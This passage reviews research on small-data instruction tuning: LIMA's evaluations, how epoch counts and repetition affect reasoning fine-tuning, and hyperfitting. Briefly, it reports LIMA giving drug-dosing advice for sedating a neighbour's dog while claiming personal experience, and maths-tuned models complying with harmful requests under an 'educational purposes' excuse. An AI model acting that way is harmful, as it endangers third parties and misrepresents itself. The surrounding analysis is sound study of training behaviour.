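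| LIMA against | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other model preferred | LIMA's estimated share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The Alpaca row is the most informative because both models in it started from the same LLaMA model. The team tuned one of them on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples collected from an OpenAI model, and people still preferred LIMA's answers twice as often as that model's. The other rows compare LIMA with commercial models of April 2023 that differed from it in almost every respect.

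### How far LIMA's behaviour carried over

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 answers by hand. Half were excellent, 38% passed and 12% failed. For 43 of the 50 prompts, the training set had an example in a related format, such as advice or a letter. The other seven were off-distribution, and the team added 13 more of this kind. Of the answers to these 20 prompts, 45% were excellent, 35% passed and 20% failed.

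"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" concludes that its model generalizes well, while conceding that the sample is small. Four failures on 20 unfamiliar prompts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6% to 44%, and six on 50 mostly familiar prompts with a rate of 5% to 24%. The true rate could therefore be the same for both kinds of prompt, or several times higher for unfamiliar ones. The analysis also has no comparison with untuned LLaMA given a careful prompt, so it doesn't show whether tuning created a new disposition or brought out one that was already latent.

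One of the off-distribution answers seems to mix a template with something more flexible. When the team asked LIMA to order a pizza, it gave instructions for using the Domino's website, with an empty placeholder for the link. Then it explained that it couldn't place the order itself because it had no credit card details. The instructions resemble the how-to articles in the training set, whereas the explanation fits this request.

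Safety was a harder test for LIMA, which had only 13 training examples that declined a harmful request in part or in full. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, which leaves 18 of the other 20. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it recommended a drug and described the dosing when a user wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food. Zhou and colleagues found that unsafe answers were more likely when the malice was implicit. A model that had learned to refuse requests resembling the 13 examples would behave this way, but so would one with weak general caution, and ten prompts are too few to tell which it was.

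The dog answer also includes the claim "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." The team had removed first-person answers from the Stack Exchange data. Other parts of the training set may have contained some, but the model could easily have learned to write like a forum user during pretraining.

The clearest evidence for elicitation comes from conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had one prompt and one response. In ten live chats, the model failed on 15 of 42 turns, and in six of the chats it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. The team then added 30 example dialogues and trained again from the original LLaMA. In ten new chats with the same opening prompts, the new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to teach a model how conversation works, so most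 of the ability must have come from pretraining.

The earlier chats are more relevant to dispositions. LIMA gave acceptable answers on about two thirds of turns in a format it had never trained on, which memorized templates alone would not easily explain. But it failed on more than a third of turns, so the helpfulness it had learned from single questions only partly carried over.

Six training examples that asked for a specified structure made a similar difference to document structure. Without them, LIMA answered a request for a coffee-shop marketing plan with an executive summary that ignored the headings in the prompt. With them, it used the requested headings, although the training set had no marketing plans. The model could copy those headings only from the prompt, so it had learned something more general than a fixed layout. However, Zhou and colleagues show only two such comparisons.

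### What the raters were rewarding

The test prompts weren't fully independent of the training prompts. One group of the paper's authors wrote 200 of the training prompts, and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. According to a footnote, the groups had significant contact beforehand, which left shared assumptions visible in the data.

People may also prefer answers for their length and formatting as much as for their accuracy. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people who had first said which qualities mattered to them. Among answers to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language were at least as closely linked to the ratings as text measures of the qualities people had been asked about, such as factual accuracy. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Chatbot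 Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. On its scale, votes favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) more than factual correctness (0.11), and slightly disfavoured admissions of uncertainty (−0.05).

LIMA's style suits judges who prefer long, tidy answers. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Long Is More for Alignment* that a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on LIMA's data wrote answers averaging about 212 tokens, more than twice as long as those of the same model tuned on all of Alpaca. If the 65-billion-parameter models differed in the same way, length may explain part of LIMA's win. A memorized template could produce such answers as well as a disposition could.

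The same problem affects LIMA's result on the amount of data. Training a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the scores ChatGPT gave its answers. But the grading instructions described a top-scoring answer as one made easy to read by headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Scores based on those instructions could easily fail to reflect gains in accuracy once the format was right.

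*MetaAI* also objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks of knowledge, coding or truthfulness, and that they tried the 30 safety prompts only on LIMA, so there is no way to judge whether 80% was good for its time. One commenter on the post argued that human evaluation is generally better than benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into training data, and that GPT-4 was a very demanding standard for a model tuned with so few resources. Another pointed out that alignment training wasn't expected to raise scores on knowledge benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

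### Later tests of the hypothesis

Later experiments support the claim that small sets are enough for many purposes, but not that LIMA's examples were special. Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMIT* that 1,000 to 6,000 examples gave good results on both traditional benchmarks and evaluation by another model. Zhao and colleagues tuned a model on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, it beat a model tuned on LIMA's hand-picked data in 46% of comparisons and lost in 28%, although the two models wrote answers of similar length. The researchers suggest that long responses are harder to memorize, which pushes the model to learn the style instead.

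In the largest comparison, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models from 12 base models and ten datasets. At 1,000 examples each, LIMA brought no substantial gains over Alpaca or UltraChat, another general dataset. Models tuned on 20,000 examples were not consistently more accurate than those tuned on 1,000. Datasets to which the base model already assigned high probability tended to help most, as the elicitation reading would predict. Harada and colleagues also mapped the probabilities that models assigned to a fixed set of test text after each of 1 to 10 epochs. Whatever the dataset, the models moved towards a common region of the map. This is some evidence that the models did not mainly store their own datasets' wording, which might have made them drift apart, but it is weak because it rests on a two-dimensional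 map of nearly 2,000 measurements.

The main dispute is over abilities such as reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that the hypothesis may oversimplify how models develop skills, and that evaluations need reasoning benchmarks as well as human preference. They and other critics found that performance often keeps improving with more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the original hypothesis never stated how good performance had to be. None of the three pretrained models they tested scored above 30% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of about 545 bytes (4,358 bits) raised the largest model's score to 72%, while another model needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. Whether adaptation looks superficial therefore depends on the model and the target score.

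*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* counts as superficial only what changing the model's output layer can achieve, and finds that reasoning needs more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for this restriction, since a model can contain knowledge that a single layer can't read. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that SFT isn't necessarily elicitation, because good enough demonstrations may pass on behaviour the model would never have produced on its own.

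*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined the internal activations of six pretrained models and their post-trained versions as they judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to those activations, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, post-training instead fixed the poor answers of several models. In both cases the pretrained model already held the information, and later training mostly changed how the model used it. This partly agrees with the hypothesis, although some of the changes were in early layers and not just in the model's final output.

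Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to otherwise identical tuning data. The model's judgments improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages, where it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Its answers on chat messages followed a probe that Laubrock had fitted to news texts in the pretrained model. A template would not carry over to such a different kind of text, so the small addition had produced a broader tendency, though one that was wrong for chat messages.

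### The number of epochs

The raters hired for PALMS and LIMA never compared versions of a model trained for different numbers of epochs. PALMS used two epochs throughout because earlier experiments at OpenAI had favoured about two, so heavy repetition can't be the cause of its results. LIMA used more epochs, but it also used more examples, a different base model and a different test, so comparing the two studies can't show what the extra epochs did. LIMA also used ChatGPT to score answers from successive checkpoints of a single run. The scores rose with more training, but the grading instructions favoured headings and lists.

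Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared different numbers of epochs using separate training runs. They tuned 7-billion-parameter models on LIMA's data and on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers under 16 combinations of settings, with either 3 or 15 epochs. GPT-4o, acting as judge, generally preferred the models trained for 15 epochs. Which dataset looked better depended on the settings. The paper also lists ten earlier studies that tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 general examples. Seven of them used three epochs, and Moon and colleagues think this left many of those models undertrained.

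However, more epochs on the same data also mean more updates, as they did in LIMA's run. The best setting for Llama-2-7B used batches of 256 examples, or about four updates per epoch, so 15 epochs took roughly 60 updates and three epochs took roughly 12. The shorter run may have lost because the model had barely begun to learn, not because repetition itself helps. The judge's preferences also don't show whether the extra training taught a broader tendency or a more polished format.

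Human ratings of a single tuned model can show that a small dataset was enough to make its answers more appealing or closer to a stated position. To find out what repetition adds, researchers would need to save the model after 2, 5 and 15 epochs and have blind raters compare the checkpoints on unfamiliar topics and formats. They would also need to compare these checkpoints with a model tuned for the same number of updates on fresh examples, and with the untuned model given a careful prompt.

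## Controlled experiments on repetition in reasoning tasks

Researchers have compared training on repeated examples with training on fresh ones for reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answers, using the same number of updates for both. Repetition gave much better results, but a simple cause explains much of the difference.

### Fewer examples, more passes

Kopiczko and colleagues tuned three pretrained models on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by a stronger model. The traces covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, and were up to 10,000 tokens long. The team drew nested sets of 200 to 51,200 examples and trained for 1 to 256 epochs. Each update used one example, so one epoch on 51,200 examples took as many updates as 32 epochs on 1,600. Every combination was a separate run from the pretrained model. The team set the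 learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to the value that worked best for one epoch on 51,200 examples, so if anything it favoured the one-epoch runs.

The tests were two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. At 51,200 updates, average accuracy (%) was:

| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
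|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well with 32 epochs on 1,600 examples as with one epoch on 51,200. Its validation loss rose as the epochs increased, so by the usual standard it was overfitting badly.

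Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the models could predict every training token, and Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using that point as a signal to stop. For Qwen3-4B, stopping there would have been too late, because its best result came at 8 epochs, when it predicted 96% of training tokens, and it had lost six points by the time it reached 100%. The cause of the later fall to 12.4% is unclear. With the number of updates fixed, more epochs also mean fewer examples, so the fall could have come from too many passes or from having only 400 examples.

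More data still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. Olmo3-7B trained for 16 epochs on mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B averaged 26.1% with 400 solutions and 35.5% with 1,600. When the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the solutions, the extra data made almost no difference (20.6% against 20.8%).

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same advantage with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, trained only on mathematics traces. Over 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight epochs on about 2,500 examples beat one epoch on about 20,000 on eight of nine measures. The scores were 61.7% versus 48.0% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% versus 46.8% on GPQA. A third run used all 20,000 examples for eight epochs, with the same number of updates but eight times as many examples in each, and scored higher still, at 66.0% and 63.3%. Repetition was therefore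 a good use of limited training, but more examples still helped when the amount of training also increased.

### How much of the gain is learning to stop

Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32. The others ran on until they hit a limit of 30,000 tokens, and an answer that never arrives counts as wrong. An appendix by Kopiczko and colleagues separates the two effects for GPQA, using four attempts at each of 198 questions:

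| Epochs | Distinct examples | Finished, of 792 | Correct, of all | Correct, of finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 244 (31%) | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 488 (62%) | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 781 (99%) | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy tripled, but accuracy among finished answers hardly moved. On this test, then, nearly all of the gain came with the extra finished answers.

That doesn't quite prove that the models learned only to stop. A model that rarely finishes probably finishes the easier questions, so steady accuracy of about 40% on finished answers could hide some improvement as the model comes to answer nearly everything. The 16-epoch model finished 537 more answers than the one-epoch model and got 212 more right, which is 39% of the additional answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The extra answers therefore reflected some knowledge or reasoning, but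 the one-epoch model may have had it too. Interrupting that model's unfinished reasoning and making it choose an option would test this directly.

The AIME results are similarly ambiguous. With 16 attempts at each 2024 problem, Olmo3-7B solved 46.7% of the problems at least once after one epoch and 80.0% after 16 epochs. Failure to stop could explain this gap, because the unfinished attempts probably cluster on hard problems, which need longer reasoning. If every attempt instead had an independent 24% chance of finishing, about 99% of problems would get at least one finished attempt, and failure to stop could hardly explain the gap.

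Models can reach the correct answer and still fail to stop. In one set-up in *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), small models' answers that hit the length limit rarely marked a final result, yet the correct value often appeared early in the text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that small models trained on a larger model's traces can loop far more than the larger model does. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly wouldn't do this, so the paper takes the loops as a sign of imperfect learning. More passes over the same traces could plausibly fix that.

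The replication may have the same problem. Ren and colleagues found that their models' responses quickly got much longer early in training, then slowly got shorter. Performance tended to be worst when the responses were longest, and at that stage the models often explored unproductive paths repeatedly.

### Exposure bias and other explanations

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* that exposure bias explains why a model needs many passes to learn something as simple as stopping. SFT trains a model only to continue correct text, but in use the model continues its own output, where one odd step makes others more likely.

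This is more likely to happen in long answers. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being such a step, 2% of 200-token answers would contain at least one, compared with 63% of 10,000-token traces. If the confidence that comes with repetition makes such steps rarer, that would explain why a higher validation loss can accompany better long answers. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* suggests this as a likely cause but doesn't test it.

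Greater confidence alone probably doesn't explain the effect of repeated training. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes token choice less random, also makes a model pick its most likely tokens more often, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* found that this made reasoning models loop more. If repeated training acted only like a lower temperature, it should have produced fewer finished answers. It more likely changes which tokens the model favours, including the one that ends an answer.

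*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on long answers. Small networks learned artificial tasks, such as finding which six of 20 binary inputs determine the output. On that task, training on 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps, while training on all of the roughly one million possible inputs took more than 2,000. A small sample has chance imbalances, and repeating it makes some layers of the network grow faster, which speeds up learning in other layers. Training on a small set with random labels gave a comparable speed-up, so the benefit can't have come from the content of the examples.

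This might account for part of the repetition advantage, but most of the networks had two layers, and they started from random weights. Pretrained models have already developed their features, and nobody has shown that the same imbalance matters for them.

### What further epochs cost

Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training continues. They trained LoRA weights for Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples, far more than heavy small-data tuning uses, and compared the model after epochs 3 and 10. The training problems derive from GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection, so those two tests are in-distribution.

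| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH accuracy | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Average of six off-distribution tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K with an added sentence in the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Lexical diversity of repeated answers (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |

Perplexity on the GSM8K test solutions rose to about four and a half times its earlier value. Ruan and colleagues use the term "over-memorization" for this combination of high test perplexity and stable test accuracy. The two can occur together because a maths problem, like an open-ended question, has many good solutions besides the reference one.

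The off-distribution loss is smaller and less even than the average suggests. Nearly half of it comes from MMLU-STEM, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Questions in that test have four options, so both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, and the models must often have failed to answer in the expected form. Without MMLU-STEM, the average drop is 1.2 points, and accuracy rose on one of the other tests.

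The added sentences were harmless openings such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." They lowered the epoch-3 model's score by 1.5 points on average and the epoch-10 model's by 4.0. A small change in wording mattered more after ten passes, as we would expect if the model had memorized templates. But even the epoch-10 model solved 72% of the problems, and it can't have answered most of those from stored responses.

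The loss of variety is the clearest of these drawbacks. Given three or more attempts per problem, the epoch-3 model was more likely than the later model to solve it at least once. Raising the temperature didn't close the gap in a related test that picks the best of several attempts. Diversity also fell in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with full fine-tuning as well as with LoRA. The later model was also more overconfident, and an outsider could more easily tell which examples it had trained on.

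Ruan and colleagues also ran one experiment on a truly small dataset, 300 GPQA questions with worked solutions. Between epochs 2 and 10, perplexity on the remaining questions rose from 4.5 to 40.5, while accuracy stayed between 22% and 25%. They count this as over-memorization in another field, but guessing on GPQA gives 25%, so the model had no above-chance accuracy to lose. The untuned model had scored 5%, well below chance, and tuning probably taught it to state an option. The experiment is a good example of learning a format, but it is weak evidence on whether repeating 300 examples ten times can preserve or damage an ability.

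An open-ended test relates more closely to style. The model trained on 10,000 general instructions had its lowest perplexity, 2.9, at epoch 1. Its length-adjusted win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 5.9% at epoch 1 to 11.6% at epoch 6, and was still 10.8% at epoch 10, when perplexity had reached 21.9.

The best checkpoint therefore depends on what the developer measures. Ruan and colleagues applied different selection rules to two training methods, LoRA and PiSSA, a LoRA variant with different initial values. Their averages aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

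| Method and selection rule | Epoch chosen | In-distribution accuracy | Off-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 51.7% | 70.6% |
| LoRA, highest validation accuracy | 9 | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| PiSSA, lowest validation perplexity | 2 | 48.5% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA, highest validation accuracy | 10 | 51.4% | 65.5% |

With LoRA, the later checkpoint gained 1.3 points on familiar tests and lost 2.7 on the others. With PiSSA, it gained three points and lost nothing. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs or choosing the most accurate checkpoint among those whose perplexity stays within a set range. Their own PiSSA result shows that the loss from longer training can vary with the tuning method.

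Two remedies recovered most of what the LoRA model had lost. Averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 raised GSM8K to 78.5% and the off-distribution average to 61.4%, better than either checkpoint alone. This gain is expected under the linear theory if each checkpoint contains partly different noise. The other remedy multiplies each token's loss by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 0.99 then counts for a hundredth of its usual loss, so training does little to raise its probability further. After ten epochs, the off-distribution average was 60.9%, compared with 58.1% under ordinary training, and the GSM8K score was the same for both.

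### Why the best number of epochs varies

Two larger studies put the best number of epochs between these extremes. In *EvoLM* (2025), Qi, Nie and colleagues tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples for 1 to 32 epochs, with a separate run for each setting. Accuracy on mathematics levelled off at around 8 epochs. On code, logic, tables and common-sense questions, it peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then declined. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* used far more data, up to 2.2 million responses to 383,000 prompts, and still found gains through the fifth epoch.

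| Study | Distinct examples | Best epoch, tests close to training | Best epoch, more distant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopiczko and colleagues | 400 to 51,200, fixed updates | 8 to 64, depending on the model (all tests averaged) | Not separated |
| Ruan and colleagues, LoRA | 100,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Qi and colleagues | 100,000 | About 8 | 2 to 4 |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | Up to 2.2 million | 5 to 6 | Not tested |

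Much of the disagreement disappears after accounting for the total amount of training. Counting repeats, the model of Ruan and colleagues had processed 300,000 examples by epoch 3, while the longest runs of Kopiczko and colleagues processed 51,200. Ruan's "normal" model had therefore seen more examples than Kopiczko's most heavily repeated model, though its solutions were much shorter. Ten epochs on 100,000 examples also involve more training than 32 epochs on 1,600, despite the lower epoch count.

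The learning rate also matters. Ruan and colleagues used a fairly high rate for their main comparison, but at a tenth of that rate, test perplexity stayed low even after ten epochs. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for 16 epochs on their 20,000 traces. Most scores held or kept improving with a moderate rate that decreased over the run. When the rate was doubled and held constant, performance fell broadly, even on mathematics, and responses grew longer again.

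The starting model also limits how much repetition helps. Qwen3-4B peaked earlier than the two larger models in the first study. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models trained on the same traces copied the traces' length but gained little accuracy. A model that must produce 10,000 tokens before answering has more to gain from repetition than one that solves school mathematics in a short paragraph, because only the first has trouble stopping.

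Scores on tests far from the training data tend to fall first, but repetition isn't always the cause. When Qi and colleagues trained for one epoch and increased the data from 50,000 to 400,000 examples, mathematics scores improved steadily while scores on other subjects fluctuated and sometimes fell. Any long training on one subject can have that effect. The drop can also be temporary. When Ren and colleagues trained their models, scores on coding, science and instruction following first dropped, then recovered and ended above those of the untuned model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares this result with another study in which off-distribution accuracy rose first and fell later, and suggests that the choice of test tasks may explain the difference.

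Extra epochs can also reduce the gains from later training. Qi and colleagues followed SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers are right, and the more heavily tuned models improved less. The best checkpoint to deploy may therefore not be the best one to train further, and the survey mentions a proposal to choose the checkpoint for further training partly by validation loss.

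### Format, elicitation or a new skill

Kopiczko and colleagues split traces from a Qwen3-8B model by whether the final answer was right, then trained Olmo3-7B on 400 traces of each kind for 16 epochs (6,400 updates). Training on wrong answers gave 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for right answers. If the models had learned how to solve the problems from the traces, wrong solutions should have hurt them. One possible reason they didn't is that wrong answers come from harder problems, whose traces show more varied attempts. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, where correct traces improved mathematics but incorrect ones transferred more widely to other reasoning tasks.

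The survey also cites work in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, a result interpreted there as a sign of format imitation. Yet format and elicitation are hard to separate here, because writing out steps, checking them and then stopping is a format that lets a model use knowledge it already has.

Kopiczko and colleagues tested forgetting with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They compared the probabilities a model gives to the options, so the model doesn't have to write anything and the stopping problem doesn't arise. Training for many epochs on 200 examples and training for one epoch on larger sets both lowered the score below that of the pretrained model, though repetition lowered it less. Neither kind of training seems to have added general knowledge. Repetition may have done less damage simply because updates become very small once a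 model has memorized its examples.

In experiments by Ren and colleagues, the model learned something broader than wording to copy. They trained Qwen3-14B for eight epochs on traces of Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and the model's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA, a science benchmark. The traces contained no science, so the model had to be using a general procedure such as trying, checking and backtracking, or finishing more of its answers, or both. Models trained on mathematics traces also became more willing to meet harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes, an excuse that no template from a maths solution would produce.

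Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained LoRA weights for a nine-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to competition problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once, with the same number of updates. Both solved about 95% of new problems, as did the untuned model when Sheikh made it reason first. Repetition brought no advantage, presumably because accuracy had almost no room to improve.

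Sheikh then gave both versions one epoch of ordinary instruction tuning on 8,544 unrelated examples. The model trained once on each solution still solved 94.8% of the problems, but the one trained repeatedly on the same solutions dropped to 86.0%. With a shorter, harsher round of the same tuning, the latter solved only 59.3%. A third version, which had seen the same 579 problems just as often but with a different solution nearly every time, was unharmed. The damage therefore came from repeating identical text rather than from having few problems.

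The later tuning had only suppressed the ability. Five updates on 160 new maths solutions restored almost all of the lost accuracy, as did 20 updates on general chat answers that showed how to reason before answering but contained almost no mathematics. Sheikh leaves open how repetition made the ability so easy to suppress. Greater confidence alone doesn't seem to explain it, because another version became much surer of its most likely tokens without repeated texts and was unharmed.

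Repetition was worse from the start for a skill the model lacked. Sheikh taught the same model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, a task it got right 0.2% of the time before training. Accuracy rose to 66.3% when the model saw many worked solutions once each, but only to 37.9% when it saw a small set repeatedly. This is a single artificial task, but it fits the elicitation reading of the other results, in which repeating a few examples can be enough to bring out a procedure the model already has, while teaching a new one takes more varied examples.

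## Training to near-zero loss: the hyperfitting experiments

In the reasoning experiments, much of the gain from repetition came from answers that finished instead of running on. Experiments on hyperfitting look at a similar failure in ordinary prose, where a model writes the same sentence over and over. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (Carlsson, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for tuning a pretrained model on a small set of texts until its training loss is close to zero. Validation loss gets far worse, yet people prefer the text the model writes.

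### Greedy decoding and loops

A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, so a program needs a rule for choosing one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such rules, notes that greedy decoding can miss a good continuation that begins with a less probable token.

In long texts the bigger problem is repetition. A phrase that has just appeared becomes more probable, and each repeat raises its probability again. Greedy decoding follows a single candidate text, so it cannot try another path once a loop begins, as *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) points out. In one example from Carlsson and colleagues, the small model TinyLlama continued a story about a man remembering a family holiday. It repeated "He had to tell her he was going to be a dad" until it reached the length limit. *Repetitions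 are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback when a model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain, and as more common in smaller models.

The usual remedy is to sample each token at random in proportion to its probability. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

### What the raters preferred

Carlsson and colleagues tuned four language models on the same 2,000 passages of fiction, each 256 tokens long. They trained all the weights for 20 epochs with eight passages per update, for a total of 5,000 updates. They used a very small learning rate (0.000001) to preserve what the models had learned in pretraining. The passages had no prompts or responses, so the training closely resembles SFT, except that the model learns to predict every token of a story.

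The test used 300 human-written texts, 100 each from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News. A model received the first 32 tokens of a text and generated the next 224. Three raters then compared its continuation with the original. The score is the share of judgments in which the rater preferred the model's text or called the two equally good.

| Model | Untuned, greedy | Untuned, top-p sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy | Perplexity on the 32 opening tokens |
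|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% | 245 → 467 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% | 34 → 545 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% | 36 → 389 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | Not tested | 52.4% | 29 → 255 |

Hyperfitting raised every score, and TinyLlama then scored about as well as an untuned model more than 60 times its size. But for Llama 3.1 8B, sampling without any tuning produced three quarters of the gain that hyperfitting did. The remaining 4.4 points are about 1.9 standard errors even if all 900 ratings are treated as independent, so they could be due to chance. On shorter continuations of 96 tokens, the hyperfitted model scored 50.1% and the untuned model with sampling scored 50.5%. The advantage over sampling is clearer for the other two models in the table.

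Carlsson and colleagues also measured the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of different tokens in a text divided by the total number. Over the last 96 tokens of each continuation, hyperfitting raised Llama 3.1 8B's TTR from 0.345 to 0.626, while the human originals averaged 0.738. A high TTR doesn't mean a text is good, since random words would also score well, but a text stuck in a loop almost always scores badly.

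Perplexity jumps mostly because the hyperfitted model is more confident in its predictions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and it is zero when one token has all of it. Across the full human-written texts, hyperfitting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average entropy from 3.47 to 1.46 and raised the average probability of its top token from 48% to 74%. In one news text, "Manchester" is followed by "City". The untuned model gave "United" a probability of 42% and "City" 21%, while the hyperfitted model gave them 93% and 2%. Loss on "City" therefore rose from 1.6 to 3.9, although "United" is also a sensible continuation.

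Neither "Manchester" nor "United" appears in the 2,000 passages. The model must have learned in pretraining that the two words go together, so in this case tuning strengthened an association it already had.

### How much of it is recitation

The hyperfitted models rarely recited the 2,000 passages they had nearly memorized. Carlsson and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that each generated text shared with the training set. For Llama 3.1 8B this averaged 5.8 tokens, up from 4.0 before tuning, and fewer than 2% of the hyperfitted models' texts shared a run of more than ten. Real recitation did happen occasionally, with runs of up to 37 tokens for Llama and 40 for DeepSeek, compared with maximums of seven and nine before tuning.

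They then blocked verbatim copying from the training set. Whenever the last five tokens matched a training sequence, they ruled out the token that came next in that sequence, once the current word was complete. The score for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 42.9% to 41.2%, DeepSeek's fell by about one point and TinyLlama's rose slightly. The block catches only exact wording, so it would miss a borrowed plot or paragraph structure.

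An appendix gives a more revealing breakdown, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's texts that contain at least one overlap of more than five tokens:

| Opening taken from | Untuned | Hyperfitted on fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 38% | 85% |
| BBC News | 8% | 29% |
| Wikipedia | 4% | 4% |

After tuning, phrases from the training set became much more common where the prompt resembled that set, as you would expect from memorized templates. But in a second round of ratings, the same model's score on Wikipedia openings rose from 26.0% before tuning to 40.4% after. Memorized phrases can't explain that gain, because they were no more frequent there than in the untuned model's text.

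### What the training text contributed

Three further experiments changed the data. In the first, Carlsson and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same passages in different orders. Any two of the models disagreed on about 30% of their top predictions, even when the only difference in training was that two passages had been swapped. The content of the passages alone therefore doesn't determine which words a hyperfitted model will favour.

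The second experiment trained TinyLlama on fewer passages while keeping the number of updates at 5,000. With 16 passages, each seen about 2,500 times, TTR was still above 0.5, roughly double the untuned model's 0.25. Carlsson and colleagues' code page lists good results with as few as eight passages, but their paper describes eight as drastically worse than 16. This may be because every update then uses the same eight passages. Nobody rated the generated texts, so the experiment measured repetition, not quality.

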